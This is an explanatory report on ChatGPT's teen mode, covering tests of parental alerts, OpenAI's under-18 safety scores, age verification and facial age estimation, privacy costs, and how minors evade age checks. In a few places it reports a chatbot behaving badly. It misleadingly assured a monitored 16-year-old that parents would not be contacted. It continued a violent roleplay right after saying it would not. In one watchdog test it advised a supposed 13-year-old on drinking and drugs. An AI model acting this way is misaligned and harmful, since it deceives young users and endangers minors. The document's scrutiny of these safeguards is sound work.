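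Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single one is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected the first time she wrote about wanting to die.

OpenAI disputes the test. After reviewing a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". The company also thinks a technical issue may have delayed messages, according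 to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period but still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's objection removes part of the evidence, because results from an account linked for an hour don't show how the system works for families who linked theirs months ago. The institute doesn't report how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, so it is unclear how much evidence is left. If the system really caught 80% of such conversations, it would miss two in a row about 4% of the time (0.2²) and five in a row about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), assuming the misses were independent.

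The delay could also explain the pattern Common Sense Media noticed. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of sensitive conversations, but they had also been in use for weeks, well past any three-hour delay. To separate the two explanations, a tester could link two accounts, wait a week, use one only for homework and the other for sensitive subjects, and then hold the same conversation on both.

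But a three-hour delay can't explain the results from the older accounts. Testers used those accounts to send 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, which triggered four alerts. Parents wouldn't need an alert for every prompt, since one good alert may be enough for them to act. But one of the four took three days to arrive, while OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour.

A family faces the delay only once, after linking accounts, so it matters less to them than to a tester, unless a parent linked the accounts because they were frightened about their child that evening. OpenAI has since added the delay to its help page, which now says it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent.

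Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT told the user of a linked account with a stated age of 16 that it would not contact their parents, although the parental alerts were on. This misleading assurance conflicts with OpenAI's commitment to be clear with teenagers about what they can expect, though it might encourage a teenager to keep talking.

For comparison, the institute says that when its testers disclosed similar problems to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. These apps have an easier task because a larger share of their users are probably in trouble, so a smaller share of their alarms will be false.

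The institute has reasons both to go easy on OpenAI and to be hard on it. The OpenAI Foundation pays for some of its work, Engadget reports. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the institute's funders include makers of products it evaluates but have no control over its results. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules, and it sponsored a California law on chatbots and minors that OpenAI endorsed.

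### OpenAI's first scores for under-18s

Alerts help only some families, but every teenager in teen mode should get safer answers. OpenAI published its first test results on whether they do in its August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, where a perfect score is 1.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and services, dangerous challenges and activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
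| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Luna is a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside Sol. The scores are presumably the share of responses that follow OpenAI's rules, as in the card's other tests of prohibited content. If so, Sol broke the rules on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities in 13.5% of cases, about half the 27.5% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Both new models had their second-lowest score in this category, after eating disorders. Both scored lower than the June model only on emotional reliance.

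OpenAI built this test from some of the most challenging examples in real use, including some in which a user tries to draw out a prohibited answer. It warns against treating results such as the 13.5% failure rate as estimates of how often failures normally occur. If one in 50 of teenagers' questions about alcohol or betting were as hard as the test cases, and Sol handled all the others perfectly, it would fail on 0.27% of them. OpenAI also tests the model without ChatGPT's separate safeguards, which may stop some bad answers from reaching a teenager.

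It is less clear whether the new models have improved. OpenAI claims "gains" on age-restricted goods and sexual content, but says in the next sentence that it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. Chance could plausibly explain a difference that isn't significant, so OpenAI shouldn't call it a gain without mentioning that.

The published scores are also hard to square with the second statement. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant and Sol each answered n cases once. The standard error of the difference between their scores on age-restricted goods is then

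√((0.725 × 0.275 + 0.865 × 0.135) / n) ≈ 0.562 / √n

The improvement on age-restricted goods is 0.14, which would be significant at the usual 5% level (more than 1.96 standard errors) with 62 cases. The test should have had more than that, because the scores for Sol and Luna differ by only about 0.008. If both models answered the same n cases once each, the smallest possible gap between different scores would be 1/n, so there must have been more than 100 cases. The improvement should therefore be significant.

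There are several possible explanations. OpenAI may have collected several answers to each of a few cases, used a stricter statistical test, or made a mistake in the text. It doesn't give the number of cases or a margin of error, so readers can't tell which is right. Its list of gains is also odd because it includes sexual content, where Sol's score rose by less than one point, but omits eating disorders, where it rose by 17.

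Sol probably improved on age-restricted goods, but the score is too broad to show what changed. It combines those goods with dangerous challenges and activities, so the model might have become much better at discouraging viral stunts but no better at refusing to help a 14-year-old buy vodka. OpenAI also counts violations, so a refusal to explain what "−6.5" means would presumably pass.

### What changed when the teen mode arrived

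Common Sense Media checked for missing help as well as harmful content. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and decided in advance that 201 called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from linked accounts with a stated age of 13, before and after the launch, and recorded what each response contained. The table covers those 201 prompts.

| The response included | Before | After |
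|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

About 66 responses named a hotline before the launch, and about 46 did afterwards. With 201 prompts, the falls for hotlines and for professionals are slightly bigger than chance would usually produce, but the fall from 77% to 74% is not. ChatGPT offered fewer kinds of help after the launch, but about a quarter of the responses offered none of the three both before and after it.

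The averages combine conditions with very different results. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. These figures exclude prompts that the psychiatrists thought didn't call for a crisis resource.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, almost every response to these prompts contained at least one question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. When a teenager says that a friend has sent a goodbye message and isn't answering, asking where the friend is may well be the most useful reply.

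The responses became about half as long, which Common Sense Media welcomes, but they also became harder to read. On matching prompts, the reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, while a 13-year-old is usually in seventh or eighth grade.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It wouldn't help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and it identified when her symptoms were physically dangerous. The clinicians who reviewed the responses judged much of the content sound, and better in some areas than before the launch.

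These results are compatible with Sol's score of 0.987 on self-harm, because OpenAI counts responses as failures if they contain something prohibited, while Common Sense Media also counts those that leave out something important. A sympathetic reply with no dangerous details and no hotline would pass OpenAI's test and fail Common Sense Media's.

But the teen mode may not have caused the changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main models on 6 August, near the end of the first round of testing, which ran from 13 July to 17 August. The second round used only the new models. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from changes in the underlying model. It could have separated them by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. If hotlines had also become rarer in the answers to adult accounts, the model would be the more likely cause.

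Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the teen version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the earlier ChatGPT, and that parents won't be able to see this. The results on hotlines and questions suggest that its behavior did change in some ways, though not always for the better.

Common Sense Media rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18 and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The institute considers each harm's severity and likelihood rather than taking an average, and failing to reliably detect one of five severe harms is enough for the worst mark on safety. The rating doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse. Common Sense Media (2025) rated the chatbot "High Risk" in October 2025, after parental controls arrived, and a month later gave its mental health support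 the same "Unacceptable Risk" rating that the product has now.

### Drugs, alcohol, gambling and weapons

Drugs were one of the better subjects in the October assessment. The share of responses about substance use that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58%, while that share fell for most of the other conditions that Common Sense Media reports. ChatGPT missed the institute's 95% threshold on three of its five severe harms, but helping a minor get or use dangerous substances wasn't one of them. In one exchange, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager get pills for exam week but didn't suggest talking to an adult, a doctor or a hotline, so a teenager already taking such pills would have got no help.

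The assessment has no separate scores for alcohol, gambling or weapons. In one of the roleplay tests, ChatGPT said it would not play a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then continued it in the next sentence. This breaks OpenAI's rule against violent roleplay with minors, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would help a minor get a gun.

The institute also compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17 and detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated them. A single set of rules is a poor fit for regulated subjects, because a British 17-year-old who may be able to buy beer legally in a few weeks needs different advice from a 13-year-old.

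The 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gives some idea of how ChatGPT behaved before OpenAI introduced parental controls and age prediction. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT sometimes suggested which drugs to take and how to combine them. The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues* describes ChatGPT advising a supposed 13-year-old boy who asked how to get drunk quickly, and later giving him a plan for a party that combined alcohol with illegal drugs.

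FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quotes OpenAI as saying that conversations can begin harmlessly and move into more sensitive territory, and that its work was continuing. Many conversations may develop that way, but a 13-year-old who asks how to get drunk raises the sensitive subject in his first message.

The researchers deliberately asked about dangerous things, so the share of responses they classed as dangerous isn't an everyday failure rate either. The contrast with the refusal over exam pills a year later is encouraging, but a few conversations on different subjects can't show how much safer ChatGPT has become.

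In a smaller test, reported in *The Illusion of AI Safety* (October 2025), the group gave the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference could be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish that GPT-5 was worse, but it gives no sign that it was better.

Yu and colleagues (2025) tested filters rather than chatbots in *YouthSafe*. They assembled more than 12,000 labelled conversation extracts covering 78 types of risk to young people, such as grooming and emotional overreliance. Existing moderation models missed many of these risks, so the researchers trained one that did better. A filter like this could help a developer notice that a teenager's conversation has become risky, but its score does not measure whether the chatbot then gives the teenager a good answer.

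Other companies' teen protections have not been rated much better. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates Google's Gemini with teen protections "High Risk" and Meta AI "Unacceptable Risk". These ratings cover each product as a whole, so they don't show how either chatbot answers a teenager who asks about whisky or betting odds.

None of these results show how ChatGPT would answer the 16-year-old who asks what "−6.5" means, even if OpenAI correctly identified him as a minor. ChatGPT could explain it plainly, refuse to discuss betting, or help him open an account in his brother's name, and OpenAI's combined score could be the same.

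## How do adults prove their age, and what does it cost in privacy?

Adults whom ChatGPT has mistaken for minors can correct this by verifying their age through Persona, but what they have to submit depends on where they live.

### From the email to the adult version

OpenAI describes the process on its help page:

1. She opens the age setting in her account and chooses "Verify age", which takes her to Persona.
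2. Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government document, or both. In Italy it may ask for both.
3. A document must show her full name, date of birth and face, but she may cover the ID number. Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo on the document with her selfie.
4. Persona sends OpenAI the result, and ChatGPT lifts the teen rules, sometimes after a short delay.
5. Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days of the check.

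OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, but not the selfie or document itself. Which one it receives presumably depends on whether Persona saw a document or only a face. TechRadar reported in January 2026 that Persona passes back only a yes or no, which would reveal less, but the current help page contradicts this. OpenAI has a use for a minor's date of birth, because it moves verified 17-year-olds out of teen mode when they turn 18, but it has no such use for an adult's.

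The promise to delete covers the uploaded document and selfie. It doesn't mention details that Persona may have read from them, such as the user's name.

In return, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account. The help page presents verification as an option for anyone who doesn't want OpenAI to predict their age, but only some accounts are eligible. The settings don't show "Verify age" to users whom OpenAI already counts as adults, so adults whom the software has classified correctly may be unable to opt out this way. They can still object by email to OpenAI's use of their data for age prediction.

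### How well can software judge age from a face?

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age in years from a photograph. Developers train it on photographs of people whose ages they know. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) calls facial age estimation the most widely adopted statistical way of estimating age.

A provider that estimates a user's age from a selfie can delete the photo as soon as it has the estimate. Matching a selfie to a passport photo checks that both pictures show the same person, so the user has to supply both and reveals more personal information than with a selfie alone.

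*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of software that estimates age from photographs. The tests are done for NIST, the American standards institute, and the results are updated as companies submit new versions. By August 2025 it covered 33 algorithms. On immigration-office photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, the average error in either direction ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the algorithm. Errors were usually larger on poorer pictures. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-check company, was off by an average of 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border, which are probably closer to a selfie at home.

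The software also tends to overestimate some people's ages and underestimate others'. The NIST team ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Even in the best case, the estimates varied by about two years, and the software generally overestimated his age by several years. An adult whose age it underestimates may keep getting a wrong result however many selfies she takes.

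The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) includes Persona, which is missing from NIST's August 2025 results. The Australian government funded the trial, which tested software from 13 companies on more than 27,000 facial images. The average error was 2.15 years for people aged 16 and 17 and 2.41 years for those aged 18 to 20. Persona's error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across different groups of people.

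An error of two years is large when enforcing an exact age limit, even though it is small for a guess at a stranger's age. When the Australian testers set the limit at 16, software from six companies wrongly passed 73% of 15-year-olds. The testers excluded two other companies from this figure because their software did especially badly.

### Why a 19-year-old may need a document anyway

The usual remedy is to add a *buffer*, so the software only admits people it estimates to be well above 18. In the Australian trial's example, a service accepts anyone who appears to be 21 or over, refuses anyone who appears to be under 15, and sends everyone else to another check, such as an identity document. A 19-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly would still have to go through that second check.

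According to the trial, wrongly admitted minors "tend to zero" when the estimated age must be at least 21 or 22. NIST's figures are higher. With a pass mark of 22, the best algorithm admitted 1.5% of minors, the median one 9.3%, and the worst 50%. Raising the pass mark to 25 cut the median to 2.3%.

The table shows how this affects adults with one of the more accurate algorithms, from the company Regula. The minors are aged 13 to 17, weighted toward the older ones, and the adults are spread evenly from 18 to 71. The last column is a calculation.

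| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors wrongly passed | Adults sent to another check | Adults who really are below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The last two columns nearly match, so almost all of the burden on adults comes from the buffer, not from software that mistakes 40-year-olds for teenagers. More accurate software would help mainly by letting a service choose a smaller buffer.

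The extra checks also fall almost entirely on young adults. With a pass mark of 25, about 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds would need another check. The adults ChatGPT restricts are probably younger than those in the table, because a 19-year-old writes more like a 17-year-old than a 50-year-old does, so a larger share of them would need a document.

OpenAI hasn't published the pass mark for its selfie check. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, Persona, which runs the check, lets each client set the pass mark, so OpenAI would choose its own. The scheme says Persona can also move uncertain cases to a stricter check.

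### Errors by sex and skin tone

Most algorithms overestimate the ages of teenage girls more often than teenage boys. The table uses results from Hanaoka and colleagues to show the share of 17-year-olds whom two algorithms estimated to be 25 or over.

| Region of birth | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 12% | 2.0% |
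| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.6% |

Some of these groups are small, and the margins of error reach three percentage points. A few algorithms instead overestimate boys' ages more often than girls'.

If the software overestimates young women's ages too, they should pass a selfie check more easily than young men, who would then have to show documents more often. A newer result fits this. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that an Entrust algorithm wrongly failed 6.0% of female and 12.8% of male subjects, among the lowest rates in NIST's tests.

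NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't measure skin tone. The Australian trial did measure it, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. The average error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The trial concluded that there was "no significant evidence of adverse impact", because no group's error was more than 25% above the overall average.

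That test is lenient. It comes from American employment law, where it compares the rates at which employers select people from different groups. An average error also doesn't show how many people in each group get the wrong result. Elsewhere, the same report says that the software wrongly passed more people with darker skin, and that the trial tested too few Indigenous Australians to draw firm conclusions. The Guardian reanalysed the data and found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

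The gaps appear to be narrowing. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 update, an algorithm from the American company ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry. Its average error was 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for West African men. By May 2026, the lowest share of minors wrongly passed at a pass mark of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Biometric Update doesn't give the ages of the minors tested, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the older ones.

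### Documents and faces can leak

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into the systems of an outside customer-service provider. Discord said the attacker may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. Adults whom ChatGPT restricts are in much the same position, since they may also submit identity documents to prove their age.

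The documents leaked from a support desk, not from an automated age check. Persona's seven-day rule would reduce the damage from a similar theft at Persona, but it wouldn't protect a passport photo that a user had emailed to someone else.

Suppose the 45,000 restricted adults in the earlier example of a million accounts all verify their age, spread evenly over a year. If the provider deletes each person's files after seven days, it holds about 860 people's files at any time (45,000 × 7/365). Quick deletion therefore protects people much better against a thief who copies everything on one day, and would get those 860, than against one who stays unnoticed all year and could collect all 45,000.

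In February 2026, security researchers found code for one of Persona's websites on a publicly accessible server. The code described checks that go far beyond age, such as comparing faces with watchlists. The researchers did not find users' documents, and a feature in Persona's code doesn't show that OpenAI uses it to check ages. But the discovery gave people who had sent Persona a selfie reason to ask what else the company could do with the image.

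Preliminary findings from Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, quoted in Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible*, warned that some companies were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. These tools require companies to keep records they would otherwise delete. The trial's final report found that most age-estimation companies kept no biometric data, but its main volume says that the review of privacy and security does not amount to clearing the 48 participants.

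### Profiling reaches people who never show a document

Age prediction affects far more users than the document check does, because it draws on what people discuss with ChatGPT and when. In the example of a million accounts, 45,000 adults have a reason to use Persona's document check, but software has to profile every unverified account.

The best privacy argument for prediction is that most adults never have to send a selfie or a document. If the service verified everyone instead, 900,000 adults would have to send one. Many people would rather have software guess their age from the questions they ask than send a company their passport, but the service doesn't ask them which they prefer.

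Software's inferences about a user's distress are more sensitive than its guesses about their age. A note that someone recently talked about suicide is health information, and it could harm them if an employer or an abusive partner saw it. Users who verify their age can still be monitored for signs of distress.

Human review reduces privacy further. In the earlier example of a distress classifier, 9,990 of the 10,890 flagged conversations involved no crisis. If trained staff reviewed every flag, they would read those 9,990 private conversations, including some by novelists and worried friends.

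OpenAI lets users choose whether their chats help to train its models, but opting out does not turn off age prediction. Users who verify their age still have to opt out of training separately if they don't want their chats used for it.

### Do identity checks stop adults from asking?

Suppose a 35-year-old man is taking more of his prescribed alprazolam than his doctor knows about. He wants to ask ChatGPT how to cut down safely, but ChatGPT has put him in teen mode and invited him to verify his age. He may close the app because he worries that his driving licence will be stored with a record of his drug problem.

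OpenAI says it receives his date of birth or an age estimate, not the licence, which would make the link weaker than he fears. But fears can affect what users do even if they are unfounded. TechRadar found users who suspected that OpenAI was preparing to identify everyone, and others who worried that their selfies might train its models despite the company's assurances. One threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

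These complaints show that some adults dislike the check, but they don't show that anyone has stopped asking about drugs or addiction. No published study appears to have measured whether people ask a chatbot fewer sensitive questions after it ties their account to an identity or a verified age. The closest evidence comes from the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Reading about terrorism while the government may be watching differs from asking a company about sedatives, so his finding makes it plausible that these checks deter questions but doesn't show how large the effect is.

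The effect could also be the opposite for some people. A man who verifies his age leaves teen mode and may then get a franker answer about his tablets. If he refuses, he can still ask, but the chatbot will answer under rules written for teenagers. How much he loses depends on how well teen mode handles drug safety.

OpenAI could reduce the fear without changing the check by telling users on the verification page, before they take a picture, that it will not receive their name from Persona, if that is true. The help page says that OpenAI doesn't receive the ID itself and gives a date of birth as an example of what it learns, so users have to infer whether it also receives their name.

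### An age signal from the phone

A phone often has an age on record because a parent or the owner entered it when setting up the account. In 2025, Apple and Google began offering tools that share this age information with apps. An app that uses Apple's tool asks for an age range. If the user or parent agrees, the app receives a range such as "18 or over", but not the birth date.

When Apple or Google supplies the age signal, the app developer needs no selfie or document. But Apple or Google then holds users' ages and may learn which apps requested them. The signal is also only as reliable as the original record. If the phone's owner typed in a birth date and nobody checked it, the signal is a self-declared age that looks more reliable than it is.

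The tools are also available to developers on recent phones, but someone who opens ChatGPT in a laptop browser may send no age signal. OpenAI's help page doesn't list a phone's age signal as a way to leave teen mode. Persona could probably process such a signal, since the Australian trial lists the company among those that combine facial estimation with other evidence, including signals from the device.

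### Proving "over 18" and nothing else

A cryptographic proof separates the organisation that sees the document from the service that needs the answer. The European Union's age verification app works roughly like this:

1. A trusted issuer checks the user's age once, for example from a passport or a national identity scheme.
2. The issuer sends the phone a digitally signed statement that its owner is over 18, without a name or birth date.
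3. A website asks for proof of age, and the phone presents the statement.
4. The website checks the issuer's signature. If it is valid, the website knows that the user is over 18.

If the phone showed every website the same signed statement, two websites could compare their records and tell that they had the same visitor, because each signature is a unique string of digits. The app prevents this by getting statements in batches and using each one only once. However, an issuer that kept copies could still work with a website to find out who had used which statement.

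A *zero-knowledge proof* closes that gap. The phone uses the signed statement to calculate a new proof that it holds a valid one, and sends only the proof. The website can check the proof but never sees the signature, so neither the website nor the issuer can trace the proof to a person. The European design began with single-use statements and planned to add zero-knowledge proofs later. Google has built such proofs into its Wallet app, which holds digital identity documents in the places that issue them.

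Even a perfect proof of age hides the user's identity only during the check. OpenAI would still have the user's email address, a subscriber's payment details, and conversations in which people often mention their name, job or street. The man with the alprazolam problem would no longer have to show Persona his licence, but his messages about the tablets would still go to OpenAI.

The European Commission published the first version of its age-verification app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test it. By the end of 2026, EU countries must also offer their citizens a digital identity wallet that can give the same kind of proof. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the app or the wallet as a way to verify age, even for users in Europe.

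Proofs of this kind also require someone to have checked a reliable record first. The Age Check Certification Scheme says that an age estimated from a face is not yet reliable enough to store in a digital wallet as proof of age. An adult without identity documents, such as a newly arrived migrant, may be able to leave teen mode today with a selfie, but would have no way to leave it if OpenAI replaced the selfie with a wallet.

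## How do minors get round age checks?

Minors can usually get the answers ChatGPT gives adults by easier means than fooling a face scan or forging a document. The 16-year-old who asked what "−6.5" means, for example, gave a false birth date.

| Route | What it avoids | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| A false birth date | Automatic teen mode at sign-up | Age prediction |
| No account | Most age-prediction signals, parental controls and alerts | Whatever the chatbot notices in the conversation |
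| A second account | Parental controls and alerts on the first account | Age prediction, with no history to work from |
| An adult's account or document | Teen mode, and age prediction if the adult has verified their age | The adult may see the chats |
| Another chatbot, a downloaded model or a search engine | Everything the first developer has built | The other service's safeguards, if it has any |

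Every route except the last leaves in place the rules that apply to all ChatGPT users, such as the ban on giving out a methamphetamine recipe.

Even for homework, it is unclear whether logging out lets teenagers get round ChatGPT's limits. Torney and Radesky asked in August 2026 how easily a frustrated teenager, given only hints, could get an answer in a logged-out session.

A second account may be hard for parents to notice. OpenAI tells parents when a teenager unlinks an account, but a teenager with two accounts can leave the first one linked and use it for schoolwork.

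If Persona compares a passport photo with a selfie, it should reject a minor using an adult's passport, but the comparison doesn't help if the adult takes part. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, notes that a parent or older sibling may complete a check for a child, or share an account that has already passed one. OpenAI stops running age prediction on verified accounts, so a child using one can go undetected indefinitely.

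An openly downloadable model can run on the user's own computer, where no company sees the conversation or can alert anyone. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people publish altered copies that refuse less.

### How many children give a false age?

In 2022, a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it, according to Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022). Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves* puts the figure at 22% by August 2024. Ofcom then cancelled the next survey, saying in *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* that its method was no longer feasible. The series therefore has no figure from after Britain's age checks began in July 2025.

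If the share were also 22% among ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, age checks with the 12% error rate that the Wall Street Journal reported would miss about 2.6 million minors.

A child who lies about their age once, to join a social media platform, can later be listed as an adult while still a minor. A nine-year-old who claims to be 13 will be 18 in the platform's records at the age of 14. ChatGPT is too new for this to have happened often. A child who claimed to be exactly 13 when it launched in November 2022 is still 16 in its records.

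BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a larger survey, which covered age checks of any kind. BMG questioned 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17 for the government in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got past at least one check, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. The share reporting success rose from 28% at ages 11 and 12 to 43% among older children.

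When children posed as someone older, the checks they faced were mostly weak. Of these children, 45% gave a false birth date, 11% used a parent's or relative's identity details, and 6% altered images or disguised themselves.

Ofcom's own research gives a much lower figure, because it covered only the past year and only stronger checks, such as those using face scans or documents. In that research, 5% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had got round such a check, though 16% said they knew how. Both surveys probably undercount, since children may not admit this to a researcher, and most of those in BMG's survey answered on a device that a parent had just handed over.

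Avoiding age checks was more common than getting past them. In BMG's survey, 53% of children said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one. Many of them wanted games or messaging apps rather than anything for adults, and BMG warns that some may have been thinking of sites that don't need a check.

### What changed in Britain after July 2025

Britain began requiring strong age checks for online pornography in July 2025. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites then fell by roughly a third. In a group of 58 sites, Ofcom found that traffic dropped sharply on those with checks and stayed broadly stable on those without. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

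These figures combine adults and children, and miss some people who use a *VPN*, software that can make a device appear to be in another country and so avoid a check that applies only in Britain. Ofcom estimates that daily VPN users rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million. An earlier estimate, using data from a different supplier, had shown the increase fading within months. Neither estimate shows how many of the new users were children. In a separate survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people.

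A VPN is less useful against ChatGPT because OpenAI's age prediction operates in more than one country. A VPN might change which documents Persona asks for, but it wouldn't make a 15-year-old's questions look like an adult's.

The best evidence on children comes from software that recorded the sites 8- to 14-year-olds visited on their own devices between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% opened a pornography site. Many of these children probably saw little or no pornography, because half of them opened only sites with age checks and 87% of all the visits lasted under 30 seconds.

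Five of the children had also visited such sites in an earlier round of tracking, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub, which had since added an age check, fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round and visited 25 different sites in the second. Five children are too few for a general estimate, but their visits show how an age check can reduce children's use of one site without stopping them from using others.

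Search engines helped children find sites without age checks. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had reached one straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms without logging in, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. On Bing the share was 54%, although Ofcom warns against comparing the two.

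### What changed in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed families just before the change and again about three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%.

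Social media use fell less than account ownership. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* describes a smaller study in the BMJ that followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. After three months, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

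Many of these children did not have to get round an age check. Among those who still had accounts, 50.2% said this was because the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% because their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% because the platform had misjudged their age. VPNs and help from parents were less common reasons. eSafety's March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed.

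*Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (The Star, 2026) gives a more encouraging eSafety figure, with account ownership falling from 49.7% to 31.3%. The figure apparently looks better because that survey asked parents rather than children, and parents may know less about their children's use than they did before. In the July evaluation, the share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

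Some activity moved to messaging apps. The share of children using them daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*. But *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

### How much of this applies to chatbots?

No published study appears to have measured how many minors get round ChatGPT's age system, so this section has to rely on evidence from other services.

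The surveys of false birth dates are the most relevant, because chatbot sign-up works in much the same way as social media sign-up. But the incentive to lie differs, since a 12-year-old has to lie to join Instagram, while a 15-year-old can use ChatGPT without lying about their age and will notice the teen rules only on some subjects. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, so a minor's incentive to lie there is closer to the 12-year-old's on Instagram.

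The traffic figures probably exaggerate how many minors would leave a chatbot altogether, because a pornography site with an age check shuts a 15-year-old out completely, while ChatGPT still helps him with chemistry. But if ChatGPT won't answer his question about betting, he can easily ask another chatbot. Unlike leaving Instagram, switching chatbots doesn't mean leaving friends behind.

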